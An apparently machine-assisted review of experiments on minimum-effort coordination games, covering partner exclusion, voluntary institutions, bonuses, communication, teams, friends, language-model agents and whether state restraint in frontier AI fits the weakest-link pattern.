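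A sudden change sometimes works better than a gradual one. Ye and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Offerman and van der Veen on subsidies for a public good after cooperation had failed. When the final subsidy was substantial, introducing it at once raised contributions more than phasing it in. Small steps may suit a group that is succeeding, because each step gives members little reason to doubt each other. After cooperation has failed, people may need a change large enough to convince them that others will respond too.

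## Do exclusion, voluntary agreements, talk or money rescue a large group?

Growing a group slowly takes time, and in the experiments so far, people who had not yet joined could not affect the members' payoffs. Experimenters have also tried to help large groups whose members all play from the start. They have let players refuse to deal with anyone who chooses a low effort, agree on a common effort level, send messages, fine one another or earn more for success. Exclusion has produced the best results in large groups, but it requires that members be able to shut someone out.

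### Choosing one's partners

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, tested whether people coordinate better when they can choose whom they play with. They ran groups of 8 and 24 at Maastricht University. As far as they knew, nobody had tested a group as large as 24 in the laboratory before. Players stayed in the same group for 30 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the 1990 experiment.

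In the control groups, everyone played with everyone. In the other groups, each player chose an effort level and, at the same time, named the members she was willing to play with. Two players became partners for the round only if each had named the other. All players could look up what every member of their group had done in every earlier round.

In the groups with partner choice, a player's reward depended on the lowest effort among her own partners and herself, not on the lowest in the whole group:

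**payoff = (number of partners ÷ number of other members) × [20 × (lowest effort among herself and her partners) − 10 × (own effort) + 60]**

A player who is partners with everyone earns exactly what she would in the standard game, and a player with no partners earns nothing. Dropping a partner therefore means giving up some points, and a player whom everyone drops does worse than in the standard game, where an effort of 1 guarantees 70 points.

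Suppose seven members of a group of eight choose 7 and the eighth chooses 1. In the standard game, each of the seven earns 10 points. If they expect the eighth to stay at 1, each does best by also choosing 1, which earns 70. With partner choice, the seven can protect themselves without matching the lowest effort. They can drop the eighth, stay at 7 and earn 6/7 of 130, or about 111 points each.

The same calculation shows why group size matters much less here. A player who chooses 7 and keeps only the partners who also choose 7 earns 130 points multiplied by the share of the other members she keeps. She earns more than 70 points if that share is above 54 per cent, whether the group has 8 members or 24. In a standard group of 24, high effort is worthwhile only if each of the other 23 members is about 97 per cent likely to match it. In the first round with partner choice, about 60 per cent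 of players chose 7 in groups of 8 and 65 per cent in groups of 24, so groups of both sizes usually had enough players who chose 7 to do well by themselves once they had found one another.

The table shows the results over all 30 rounds.

| | 8 players, fixed partners | 8 players, partner choice | 24 players, fixed partners | 24 players, partner choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of groups** | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
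| **Average effort** | 4.00 | 6.85 | 1.78 | 6.83 |
| **Average group minimum** | 2.93 | 6.27 | 1.00 | 5.41 |
| **Earnings as a share of the maximum** | 61% | 88% | 48% | 78% |

Nine of the ten groups of eight with partner choice settled at a minimum of 7 within the first ten rounds. In the tenth group, average effort never fell below 6 after that point. In the groups of 24 with partner choice, at least 98.6 per cent of players chose 7 in every round from the ninth to the second-to-last, and a few people chose less in the last round.

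There were only three groups of 24 with partner choice and three fixed groups of 24, so no two-sided test could give a p-value below 0.10. But every group with partner choice did far better than every fixed group, and the minimum effort in the fixed groups was 1 in all 30 rounds.

The fixed groups of eight did better than most earlier groups of that size. Three of the eight groups reached the efficient equilibrium for a time in the middle of the experiment, possibly because players had more rounds than usual and saw everyone's effort. The fixed groups of 24 had both advantages and still collapsed.

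Standard theory does not predict Riedl and colleagues' result. Partner choice adds a huge number of equilibria, since a group can split into clusters that each settle on their own effort level. Riedl and colleagues also calculated which outcome would prevail in the long run if players usually chose the best response to the previous round and occasionally made mistakes. In that calculation, everyone plays with everyone and chooses an effort of 1, with or without partner choice.

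### How exclusion changed behaviour

Riedl and colleagues then examined who excluded whom in the groups of eight. A player excluded a partner in the next round only 0.6 per cent of the time when the partner's effort had been at least as high as the player's own. The figure was 23.6 per cent when the partner's effort had been lower than the player's but not the lowest among the player's partners, and 38.5 per cent when it had been the lowest.

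A low performer had up to seven partners, and each of them could drop her. If 38.5 per cent did so, a low performer who had chosen 1 would earn about 43 points instead of 70.

Low performers usually raised their effort after being dropped. They did so in 81 per cent of cases if somebody else had done worse, and in 72 per cent if they had been the lowest. In more than four cases out of five, they kept offering to play with the person who had excluded them. High performers were seldom dropped, and those who were mostly kept their effort the same.

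It is hard to tell how much of the rise in effort came from exclusion itself, because almost every low performer lost at least one partner, and too few kept all their partners to serve as a comparison. The fixed groups are the best available substitute, and effort fell in those groups.

In the groups of 24, about 88 per cent of all possible partnerships formed in the first round. By the third round this had fallen to 59 per cent, but from the eleventh round on it stayed at or above 97 per cent. The group had in effect shrunk to its more reliable members and then grown back. Riedl and colleagues compare this to Weber's growth paths, except that here the players decided who came in and when. Salmon and Weber's quotas and quizzes also limit membership, but they apply before a person joins, while exclusion can respond to what she does afterwards.

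Exclusion takes away the low performer's earnings, which gives her a reason to improve, and it stops her effort from lowering everybody else's reward. *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), the published version of the study, helps to separate these two effects. Partner choice raised efficiency there even when exclusion made no material difference to the person excluded, so fear of losing money is not essential. Some people may have disliked being left out, but protecting the others could also be enough, since players who feel safe choosing 7 have no reason to lower their effort.

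That protection was strong in one group of 24, where a single player kept returning to low efforts. Other members became more and more reluctant to play with this person, who ended up with an average of 5 offers a round out of a possible 23, while everybody else averaged 21. The rest of the group stayed at an effort of 7. In a fixed group, this one player would have held the minimum down for all 24.

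Excluding a partner raised a player's earnings in the same round in about 48 per cent of cases and lowered them in the other 52 per cent. You lose earnings if, for instance, two of your partners chose 1 and you drop only one of them, because you have one fewer partner and your minimum is still 1. Players who accepted such a loss may have hoped to teach the low performer a lesson, as members of fixed pairs often do.

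Exclusion works only where members can cut the connection. An airport can refuse flights from a country with poor security, and a researcher can stop writing papers with a careless colleague. Exclusion fails on Hirshleifer's island of Anarchia, because a neighbour's low dike lets the sea in even if the other citizens stop speaking to that neighbour.

### Agreement when nobody can be excluded

Caparrós and colleagues designed their experiment for Anarchia's situation, in which everybody's effort counts whether or not they have joined anything. Their players were in fixed groups of eight. They first played ten rounds of the ordinary game, so most had already seen effort decline. In the next ten rounds, some groups could form what the experimenters called an institution. Each round went as follows:

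1. Every player said whether she wanted to join.
2. Everyone learned how many had joined. Those who had were then asked to confirm, and the institution existed only if all of them did.
3. Each member proposed an effort level without seeing the other proposals. The computer then set every member's effort to the lowest one proposed.
4. At the same time, each outsider chose an effort freely, without knowing what the institution had chosen.

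The group minimum included both the institution's effort and the outsiders' efforts.

If all eight players join, nobody can lose by proposing 7, and doing so lets the group go higher if everyone else is willing. Suppose you propose 7 and the lowest proposal is 3. In the ordinary game, you would pay for an effort of 7 and earn 50. In the institution, the computer lowers your effort to 3 as well, and you earn 90, the same as if you had proposed 3 yourself. The payoff becomes (b − c) × (lowest proposal) + K, which no longer includes the cost of wasted effort.

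Each person who joins the institution makes coordination easier, but the risk that an outsider will choose a lower level remains until everyone has joined. The institution makes one choice for all its members, so six members and two outsiders face the same problem as a group of three. Under the standard payoffs, the institution gains from going up one level only if each of the two outsiders is at least 71 per cent likely to match it. With a single outsider the figure is 50 per cent, as in a pair.

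The confirmation step makes it safe to say yes at first. A player who joins and then sees that only three others have joined can withdraw, and everyone goes back to choosing separately. Members also never have to do more than they want to, since the lowest proposal wins.

Caparrós and colleagues tested this with the standard payoffs and with the harsher ones, under which anyone above the group minimum earns nothing. Over the ten rounds, nine groups had 90 opportunities to form an institution under the standard payoffs, and eight groups had 80 under the harsher ones.

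| | Standard payoffs | Harsher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions proposed (two or more joined)** | 90 of 90 | 78 of 80 |
| **Institutions confirmed** | 80 | 48 |
| **Confirmed with all eight members** | 41 of 44 proposed | 45 of 46 proposed |
| **Confirmed with fewer than eight** | 39 of 46 proposed | 3 of 32 proposed |
| **Average minimum with all eight as members** | 5.63 | 5.51 |
| **Average minimum in all groups that had the option** | 4.43 | 3.54 |
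| **Average minimum in groups without the option** | 1.48 | 1.67 |

The difference between groups with and without the option is significant under the standard payoffs (p = 0.01) but not under the harsher ones (p = 0.13). Under the harsher payoffs, it becomes significant if we leave out the control group that chose 7 in all twenty rounds.

The size of the benefit under the standard payoffs is less certain than it appears from the table. The minimum effort in these groups did not differ significantly between round 10, before they could form an institution, and round 20. Effort stopped falling but did not clearly rise. Some of the gap between 4.43 and 1.48 may therefore have arisen in the first ten rounds, when both sets of groups were playing the same game. Under the harsher payoffs, both average and minimum effort were significantly higher at the end than in round 10 (p = 0.05), which is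 better evidence that an institution can raise effort in a group that has already done badly.

### Accepting or refusing a partial agreement

Players accepted most partial institutions under the standard payoffs and nearly always refused them under the harsher ones. Caparrós and colleagues attribute this to risk. If an outsider chooses 6, members at 7 still earn 110 under the standard payoffs but nothing under the harsher ones. The risk would be nearly the same if the outsider could choose only 7 or 1, since members would then need the outsider to be 50 per cent likely to choose 7 under the standard payoffs and 54 per cent under the harsher ones.

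Risk may not be the whole explanation, because a worried member could protect herself without withdrawing. She could confirm and then propose 1, which guaranteed her 70 points. By refusing, she also told the people who had stayed out that there would be no institution without them.

The trends over the ten rounds fit this idea. Where players refused partial institutions, the number of institutions with all eight members rose over time (rank correlation 0.87), and from round 15 the average minimum in these full institutions was 6. Where players accepted partial institutions, the number with all eight members fell (−0.76). A player who sees that the others will go ahead without her has less reason to join. But the experiment did not test this explanation separately, and the two versions also differed in how much a failure cost, so the pressure on outsiders is only a possible cause.

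Even with all eight players inside, the institution often fell short of 7, although proposing 7 carries no risk. The lowest of the eight proposals still decides the outcome, so one person who misunderstands, experiments or wants to be cautious is enough to lower it. If each member proposes 7 with a probability of 95 per cent, all eight do so only 66 per cent of the time. But the institution prevents wasted effort, so a low proposal doesn't penalise members who proposed more. At a minimum of 5.63, each member earns about 116 of the possible 130 points.

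The noisy-choice model, in which people make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff, predicts this pattern only roughly. For the last five rounds under the standard payoffs, the version that Caparrós and colleagues fitted to the data predicts an average effort of 2.54 with institutions, but the players averaged 4.82. They were also much more willing to join and confirm than the model predicted.

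### Paying more for success

A firm can make high effort more attractive by raising the bonus it pays when the group's lowest effort is higher. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, put people in groups of four "employees" who received a bonus based on the lowest effort in the group. The bonus was small at first, and most groups ended up at the lowest effort level.

Brandts and Cooper found that raising the bonus improved coordination in failing groups, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Reducing the bonus later had little effect on groups that had recovered. Restarting the game without a higher bonus was not enough for a group to recover. An increase helped less the longer a group had been failing, but it still helped.

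The threshold calculation doesn't explain all of this. In a follow-up, *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs* (2006), Brandts, Cooper and Fatas raised the bonus from 8 to 14 per unit of minimum effort, with an average effort cost of 7. For a member with the average cost, this lowers the confidence she needs in each of the three others from about 96 to 79 per cent. A larger bonus would lower it further, so it should help more. But Brandts and Cooper think the increase works mainly as a signal. Everyone sees it at the same time and knows the others have too, which gives them an occasion to try again together. Almost every player raised her effort when the bonus went up, whatever the amount.

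After that first move, some members had to keep their effort high until the rest caught up, and this worked far better when several did it than when only one did. Brandts and colleagues expected people with a low cost of effort to lead, since they had the least to lose. In one version, one member paid 1 per unit of effort and the other three paid 9. For the first step up to be worth trying, the low-cost member had to think each of the others at least 42 per cent likely to follow, while the high-cost members needed at least 86 per cent. But the players who led were those whose cost was the most common in the group, perhaps because they found it easier to predict people in the same position as themselves.

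Who receives the higher reward can matter as much as the reward itself. In *Endogenous Incentive Contracts and Efficient Coordination*, Cooper, Ioannou and Qi (2018) gave half of their players a contract with a lower fixed wage and a higher bonus, again in groups of four. Under the old contract, a player choosing between the highest and lowest effort had to be 83 per cent sure that all three others would choose the highest for it to be the better choice, and the new contract lowered that threshold to 50 per cent. Some players got the new contract at random, and others got it through an auction in which they had to accept a falling fixed wage to stay in.

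The new contract was about twice as effective when players had chosen it in this way. The auction brought together people who were already optimistic about one another, and Cooper and colleagues found that this sorting mattered more than the players' awareness of it. They tested this by predicting from players' characteristics and early choices who would have taken the new contract, and then assigning contracts without telling anyone how. When they reversed the assignment, the optimists with the low bonus made more effort than the pessimists with the high one.

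But the groups left with the old contract had fewer optimists and did worse than randomly formed groups would have. This loss cancelled out most of the gain, so average effort over everyone hardly changed. The same kind of sorting may partly explain the success of the seed groups in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Sorting can produce a strong core, but at the expense of those outside it, and the core gains little if the outsiders are pessimists whose effort still counts toward the minimum.

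All of these groups had four members. According to the potential function, a group of eight would need a reward eight times the average cost of effort, and none of the bonuses came close to that.

### Leaders, messages and small commitments

Talk costs less than a bonus, and Roberto Weber, Camerer, Rottenstreich and Knez tested its simplest form in *The Illusion of Leadership* (2001). After two rounds, a "leader" told the group that everyone would be best off if they all chose the highest effort, and the group then played six more rounds. According to Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval (2012), in *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, the statement seemed to help groups of two, but the results for groups of ten were less clear.

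Success with pairs is weak evidence that the leader helped, because most fixed pairs succeed without one. In a group of ten, each player has to think that each of the other nine is about 93 per cent likely to choose the higher level before a step up is worthwhile. After a leader's speech, each listener knows that everyone has heard the same advice, but not what the other eight listeners intend to do.

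Members can provide that information themselves by sending messages. In an experiment by Blume and Ortmann (2007), players announced their intended effort before each choice. They did not always keep to it, but efficiency still rose significantly. This agrees with what Fehr found when merged groups of six could send free messages. In an experiment by Brandts and Cooper (2007), messages from a manager raised effort more than a higher bonus alone did, and worked especially well when the employees could answer.

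Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009) let players who had just finished the game advise those about to start. The advice helped if it was almost unanimous and if everyone knew that everyone had received it. Both conditions make sense because one doubtful listener is enough to spoil the result. Riedl and colleagues reviewed this literature and judged that talk and leadership reliably produce full efficiency only in very small groups.

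A promise is more convincing if the speaker can't take it back. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (2023), Avoyan and Ramos studied communication combined with incremental commitments, in which players bind themselves a little at a time. Caparrós and colleagues list this approach among the measures for raising effort in this game.

An example shows why the increments could help. Suppose eight players are all at 1 and want to get to 7. If one of them commits to 7 at once and the others stay at 1, she loses 60 points. If they all commit to 2 before anyone commits to 3, and so on, she can lose at most 10 points at any stage. After each step, she also sees that the other seven are still willing. The rising stakes in Ye and colleagues' experiment worked in a similar way, except that their players had to play each stage for money before reaching the next.

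### Fines, disapproval and rivalry

Members who cannot exclude a low performer may still be able to punish her. Le Lec and colleagues had 32 groups of eight play the standard game for eight rounds, with everyone seeing all the efforts. Only three groups reached the efficient equilibrium. For the next eight rounds, players in 12 groups could fine one another after each round, and a fine of 20 cents cost the person imposing it 10 cents. In another 12 groups, players could send points that expressed disapproval but had no effect on earnings. The remaining eight groups carried on as before.

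Dropping one effort level saved a player 20 cents, so even a single fine could cancel that saving. By the last round, the average minimum was 3.7 in the groups with fines, 2.6 in those with disapproval and about 2 in the rest. The minimum had risen since the end of the first stage in two-thirds of the groups with fines, a sixth of those with disapproval and none of the others. But even with fines, four of the six groups that had converged on the worst equilibrium ended up there again.

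Disapproval raised average effort to 5.0 for a round or two, higher than fines did, but effort then fell to 2.6. Of the ten groups that had reached the lowest effort level before they could express disapproval, one recovered completely. Players apparently hoped that disapproval would be enough and gave up when it was not.

Competition with another group also creates pressure. Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel found in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination* (2002) that groups which had to outperform each other were more likely to reach the better equilibria. One reason could be that winning makes a higher minimum more valuable. If a possible prize raised the benefit of each step from 20 to 40 points, members of a group of eight would need to think each of the others 82 per cent likely to match them, instead of 91 per cent. A rival also gives every member the same reason to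 try harder at the same time, as a new bonus does.

### Which remedies need an outside authority?

Caparrós and colleagues object that most known solutions depend on outside money or coercion, and Anarchia has no government to provide either. Somebody has to pay for bonuses, though perhaps not for long, because groups mostly kept their higher effort after Brandts and Cooper cut the bonus. A prize for the winning group also needs a sponsor, unless the groups already compete for something they value.

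Exclusion doesn't need a central authority. Caparrós and colleagues count it as coercive, but in the Maastricht experiment each player decided for herself whom to deal with. To exclude someone effectively, she had to be able to withhold a benefit from that person and be unaffected by what they did afterwards. She also had to know who had made a low effort, which the experimenters told everyone accurately after each round.

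Members also imposed the fines, but the computer collected them, so a player in the laboratory could not refuse to pay. She also could not take revenge on the person who had fined her, because the screens hid who was who from one round to the next. Members who had to collect the money themselves could face both refusal and revenge.

Binding commitments require a mechanism that holds people to them, whereas messages require only a way to send them. The institution in Caparrós and colleagues' experiment had such a mechanism, even though joining was voluntary and it could not punish anyone. After members made their proposals, the computer carried out the lowest one, and no member could do less.

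Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, nobody gains by breaking an agreement that all the others keep. Automatic enforcement is still useful because it protects the others from a member who would break the agreement anyway, through error, doubt or a change of mind. Fehr's groups of six coordinated with unenforced messages, so an agreement of this kind might survive without a computer enforcing it, but each member would again have to trust all the others to keep it.

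## Do the results hold for teams, professionals and AI agents?

Most players in these experiments were students who decided alone and played with strangers for small sums. Governments and firms decide in groups, often deal with people they know, and may use AI agents for some of their work. Experimenters have varied each of these features.

### Teams as single players

Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2008), in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, compared groups of five individuals with groups of five three-person teams. Each of the 825 participants played one of six coordination games for 20 rounds. Two were minimum-effort games, one with the standard payoffs and one with the harsher payoffs that Caparrós and colleagues later used. In the other four, payoffs depended on the group's median choice.

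Team members discussed each decision in an electronic chat, and then each typed in the team's number. If their numbers differed, they could chat and try once more. If they failed again, they earned nothing for that round, which happened in only 3 of 3,900 decisions. Each member received the full payoff, so a choice was worth as much to a team member as to someone playing alone.

Across the six games, teams earned about 20 per cent more per person than individuals. That average includes four games without a weakest link, so it is only a rough guide to how much teams gain in a minimum-effort game. The published version, *Efficiency gains from team-based coordination* (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2010), reports on 1,101 participants and again finds that teams coordinate much more efficiently.

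Feri and colleagues explain the difference with a learning model in which players favour choices that have earned them more or would have done so. Teams gave more weight to what they could have earned, which led them toward the efficient equilibrium.

Discussion could also make a team more reliable than its members. Suppose three-quarters of people favour an effort of 7. Each member of a five-person group would then see the other four all choose 7 only 32 per cent of the time. If teams of three followed their majority, 84 per cent of teams would choose 7. Each team in a group of five teams would then see the other four all choose 7 51 per cent of the time, which is just enough to make high effort worthwhile under the standard payoffs. But if one doubtful member could stop a team from choosing 7, only 42 per cent of teams would choose it.

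Feri and colleagues describe a two-player stag hunt by Charness and Jackson in which each player was a pair of people who chose separately, without talking. Pairs did better than individuals when one vote for the stag was enough to commit the pair, and worse when both had to vote for it. A government that needs the consent of several ministries or a parliament may therefore be more cautious than the people in it.

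Forming teams also reduces the number of players. If fifteen people play separately under the standard payoffs, each has reason to choose the higher effort only if they think every other player is at least about 95 per cent likely to choose it too. If they form five teams, each team needs to think this only 84 per cent likely of every other team. Feri and colleagues suggest that large firms may organise people into teams partly for this reason. However, their experiment compared five teams with five individuals, so the teams' better results did not come from having fewer players.

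### Friends and officer candidates

Experimenters usually keep players anonymous, but Gächter, Starmer and Tufano recruited groups of friends for *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships* (2022). In each group of four, members privately rated how close they felt to each of the others. For each person, they picked one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees, and rated from 1 to 7 how readily they would call themselves and that person "we". A group's cohesion is the average of these ratings.

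The groups played a minimum-effort game with payoffs chosen to make strangers fail to coordinate. Groups with low cohesion usually fell quickly to the worst equilibrium, while those with high cohesion usually reached better ones. In the statistical model Gächter and colleagues fitted to the results, the least cohesive groups almost always end with a minimum effort of 1, and the most cohesive almost never do. They found the same pattern in a second, preregistered experiment.

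This is a correlation, since experimenters cannot randomly assign people to be old friends. But the result was the same whether people rated their closeness before or after playing, so success in the game cannot explain their closeness. Cohesion also remained a strong predictor after Gächter and colleagues controlled for many other group characteristics.

Friends might choose high effort because they plan to share their winnings. If four players divide everything equally, each bears only a quarter of the cost of her own effort. Under the standard payoffs, raising her effort by one step is then worthwhile if she thinks each of the others is more than 50 per cent likely to match it, instead of 79 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep*, Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2019) made strangers share their earnings. These groups did about as well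 as moderately cohesive groups, and the benefit quickly weakened when players were unsure whether sharing would happen. Matching the effort of the most cohesive groups took large financial incentives.

In the registered experiment, Gächter and colleagues also measured what players expected of one another and how much they cared about others' earnings. Expectations explained most of the link between cohesion and effort. Friends seem to do well mainly because they expect high effort from each other, and a visible record of success helps a growing group in the same way. But all the groups had four members, and twelve friends would need considerably more confidence in one another to choose high effort.

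Knowing the other players doesn't help with every coordination problem. In *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant* (2021), Gächter, Starmer and colleagues studied 308 Swiss officer candidates, most of whom had met only at a four-week training course. Each saw a photograph of a partner, either a classmate or someone they were unlikely to have met. They then played matching games, in which two people earn money only if they give the same answer. Unlike minimum-effort games, these games had no safe choice.

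Having a classmate as a partner raised candidates' chance of naming the same year by about 19 percentage points, but only in the first of two intakes. It made no clear difference when they had to name the same number or Swiss town, and it lowered their chance of picking the same slice of a pie diagram by about 12 points when all slices paid equally. Players in a matching game have to guess which answer stands out to their partner, and knowing the partner well may suggest too many possibilities. In a minimum-effort game everybody can see which outcome is best, so friends need only trust one another to aim for it.

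### Building workers

Construction has a weak-link structure, because one worker's poor job can spoil an energy-efficient renovation. *Knowledge acquisition or incentive to foster coordination* (Lefebvre and Martin-Bonnel de Longchamp, 2022) reports an experiment with 36 craftsmen in north-eastern France, nine of whom had taken a course on coordinating renovation work.

The craftsmen counted the ones in tables of ones and zeros, rather than just picking an effort level. Each had a target based on his own earlier speed. For five two-minute rounds, each worker's pay depended on his own performance relative to his target. For the next five, workers were in groups of three, and everyone's pay depended on the worst relative performance in the group.

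Trained workers did better than untrained ones under individual pay. Under group pay, the untrained workers caught up, while the trained workers did not improve significantly. Weakest-link pay did not cause the collapse that is common in laboratory groups of three. One likely reason is that extra counting cost the workers no money, so they lost little by working hard when a colleague did not. Group pay also always came second, so everyone had more practice by then.

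In a final stage, the three members of a group worked one after another and shared six minutes. Trained workers who did not go last performed significantly worse than they had under individual pay. Lefebvre and Martin-Bonnel de Longchamp think these workers held back to leave the last person enough time. There were only three trained groups, all from one session, so any conclusion about training is tentative.

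### Language-model agents

In some recent experiments, every player is a language model that reads the rules and past results and then chooses. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models in six games, including a minimum-effort game. In each of five rounds, ten copies of a model, divided into two groups of five, chose an effort from 0 to 10. Each copy earned twice the lowest effort among all ten, minus its own effort. The 1990 experiment had the same ratio of cost to benefit.

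The models did far better than students usually do in groups of this size. In 64 per cent of cases, play was within 20 per cent of the best outcome. But the main measure was average effort, which can be high even when coordination fails. If nine agents choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average is 9, but the minimum is 0 and each of the nine loses 10 points.

The instructions also made the game easier by telling every agent that the best outcome was for all to choose 10. Kumar and colleagues tried another wording that did not state this outright but still described high effort as the goal. Across all six games, the wording made no clear difference.

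Some of the high efforts may have had little to do with trust. Small models such as Qwen3-4B chose almost the maximum effort, but they also took nearly as much as they could from a shared resource and contributed far more than necessary in a game about avoiding a disaster. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models default to extreme choices whatever the game. Larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B, distinguished better between the games, and their average efforts in the minimum-effort game ranged from 6.1 to 9.5.

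Kumar and colleagues varied group size from 3 to 10 agents (6 to 20 in total) and found no credible effect. But they estimated one effect for all six games together, so they could have missed a decline in the minimum-effort game.

Group size might matter less for copies of one model, because copies that read the same instructions are likely to make similar choices. The threshold calculation assumes that players decide independently, which was nearly true of the people in Boczoń and colleagues' experiment. If copies always made the same choice, a group of twenty would be no riskier than a pair.

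Two experiments with stag hunts fit this explanation. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B in a version that succeeded only if all ten cooperated. The copies reached the good outcome however much they could see of one another's past choices. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) compared mixed groups of four with groups made up of two pairs from the same model families. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

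| | No messages | One-word messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Four different models** | 0% | 96.7% |
| **Two pairs of related models** | 52.2% | 100% |

Similarity is probably not the whole explanation, because the two experiments also used different rules and models. Madmoun and Lahlou's result shows that a single word can be enough to coordinate four models that otherwise fail completely. Neither experiment varied group size. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) varies group size in a stag hunt, but its agents face a different problem because they act in turn and can respond to public reports of earlier choices.

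Group size affects language models in other coordination games. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that the number of agents was a key influence on what a group ended up doing. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B could reach a consensus in groups of up to about 30 agents, GPT-4o in groups of up to about 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. Unlike success in a minimum-effort game, though, progress toward a consensus doesn't depend on every member.

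People may also learn more from experience than language models do. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares the two in groups of 2 to 17, using a game in which players adjust their choices based on feedback about the whole group. Humans clearly improved from one game to the next, while language models hardly did.

These results are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would play. Kumar and colleagues deliberately left those models out, and Ilami and Heydari used a single small model. The agents in both experiments also started together, so neither experiment tested whether a group can grow from a successful pair.

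### Stakes, power and delegates

A player in the 1990 experiment could earn at most $1.30 a round. Gärtner and colleagues multiplied payoffs by five in some groups and found no improvement, but even those sums were small compared with a firm's survival or a country's security. In 2001, Knez and Simester studied Continental Airlines, where real jobs depended on coordination. The company promised every employee a bonus if its flights met punctuality targets, which required the flight crew and the ground crews at the departure and arrival airports to work well together. A case like this has realistic stakes, but researchers cannot change one condition at a time as they can in a laboratory.

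The players in most of these experiments also had equal power. Each could lower the minimum by the same amount and suffered equally when someone else did. Brandts and colleagues gave group members very different costs of effort, and some players in Camera and colleagues' experiment gained more than others from integration. But no player in either experiment could do well alone or force a weaker player to contribute. Either ability could change the game, as the walled-in owner in Brooks's version of the island story illustrates.

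Feri and colleagues' teams come closest to governments in how they made decisions, but their members shared every gain and loss equally and answered to nobody else. Charness and Jackson's pairs add one feature of delegation, since one person's vote could commit a partner who had voted differently. The partner could not punish or replace that person.

Answering to a public may change how confident a delegate must be in the others before she raises her effort. Suppose five delegates play under the standard payoffs, and public anger doubles what each loses if she makes an effort the others don't match. To go up one level, she would have to think each of the others 90 per cent likely to follow, up from 84 per cent without the anger. If the public would be angrier about a refusal to try than about an unmatched effort, she would need less confidence.

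## Is restraint in frontier AI a minimum-effort game?

A restraint coalition is a set of states that agree to limit the development of the most capable AI systems. The experiments can guide one only if its members would face the same problem as the players. Three things would have to be true:

1. The least restrained state determines how safe everyone is.
2. A state that expects all the others to restrain prefers to restrain too.
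3. A state that restrains while another does not is worse off than if it had not restrained.

In the standard game, where high effort corresponds to restraint, the payoffs guarantee all three. For AI, the answers depend on how dangerous the systems are and how much a state would gain by building them first. Most of the literature concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most work that now needs human thought, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would greatly exceed human ability in nearly every field. Nobody can run these tests on real states, so the evidence comes mainly from models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions.

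### Does the least restrained state decide everyone's safety?

Loss of control is the danger that best fits the weakest-link pattern. If one state builds a system powerful enough to threaten humanity and cannot control it, the states that held back suffer too. Riedl and colleagues, citing the economists Sandler and Nordhaus, note that global public goods often work this way. For example, whether an infectious disease spreads depends largely on the country that does least to stop it.

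*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) combines a weakest-link game with a contest. Each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology. The loosest restrictions anyone chooses determine the probability of a catastrophe, which is equally bad for all. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning. A player who is more careful than the least careful rival therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium everyone chooses the same level of restriction, as in the minimum-effort game, and the player who values victory most determines how strict that level can be.

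Unlike in the minimum-effort game, complete safety is not an equilibrium, because a player who loosens restrictions slightly adds almost no risk but improves its chance of winning. How far players loosen them depends on how much a small lead improves that chance. In Polborn's example, two rivals each value winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. The safest equilibrium has a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe if setting restrictions 10 per cent looser than the rival's wins the contest 57 per cent of the time, and a 42 per cent chance if it wins 95 per cent of the time.

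Other dangers increase with each additional project. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) draws on surveys of researchers to put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent. If three states raced and each independently carried that risk, the total would be about 39 per cent. If one of them held back, it would fall to 28 per cent. Restraint by some states would then have some value even if others continued, unlike effort above the group minimum in a minimum-effort game.

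Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that many safety techniques can benefit everyone once somebody has developed them. That makes safety research closer to a best-shot good. The economist Scott Barrett also treats such cases separately in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), with one chapter on weakest links and another on "mutual restraint", or agreeing what states should not do. An agreement to hold back is therefore a weakest-link problem only if a single project could do most of the harm.

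### How large can the temptation be?

In the standard game, a player who drops one step from full effort loses b − c = 10. Suppose being less restrained than the others also gives her an advantage worth g, such as a military or commercial lead. Dropping one step then changes her payoff by g − 10, so full restraint is an equilibrium only while g is below 10.

Suppose two players choose between 7 and 6, g is 15, and a player left behind loses as much as the other gains. Both earn 130 if they stay at 7 and 120 if they both drop to 6. If only one drops, she earns 135 and her partner earns 95. Whatever the other does, each player earns more by dropping, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The growth experiments do not apply to it, because Weber's newcomers could not earn more by choosing a lower number than the rest of the group.

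An advantage below 10 still makes coordination harder. With the same payoffs, a player should stay at 7 only if the chance that her partner will also stay is above (10 + g)/20, which is 50 per cent when g is zero, 75 per cent when it is 5 and 90 per cent when it is 8. In a group of eight where a drop by any one player does the same damage, raising g from zero to 5 raises the confidence she needs in each of the other seven from 91 to 96 per cent.

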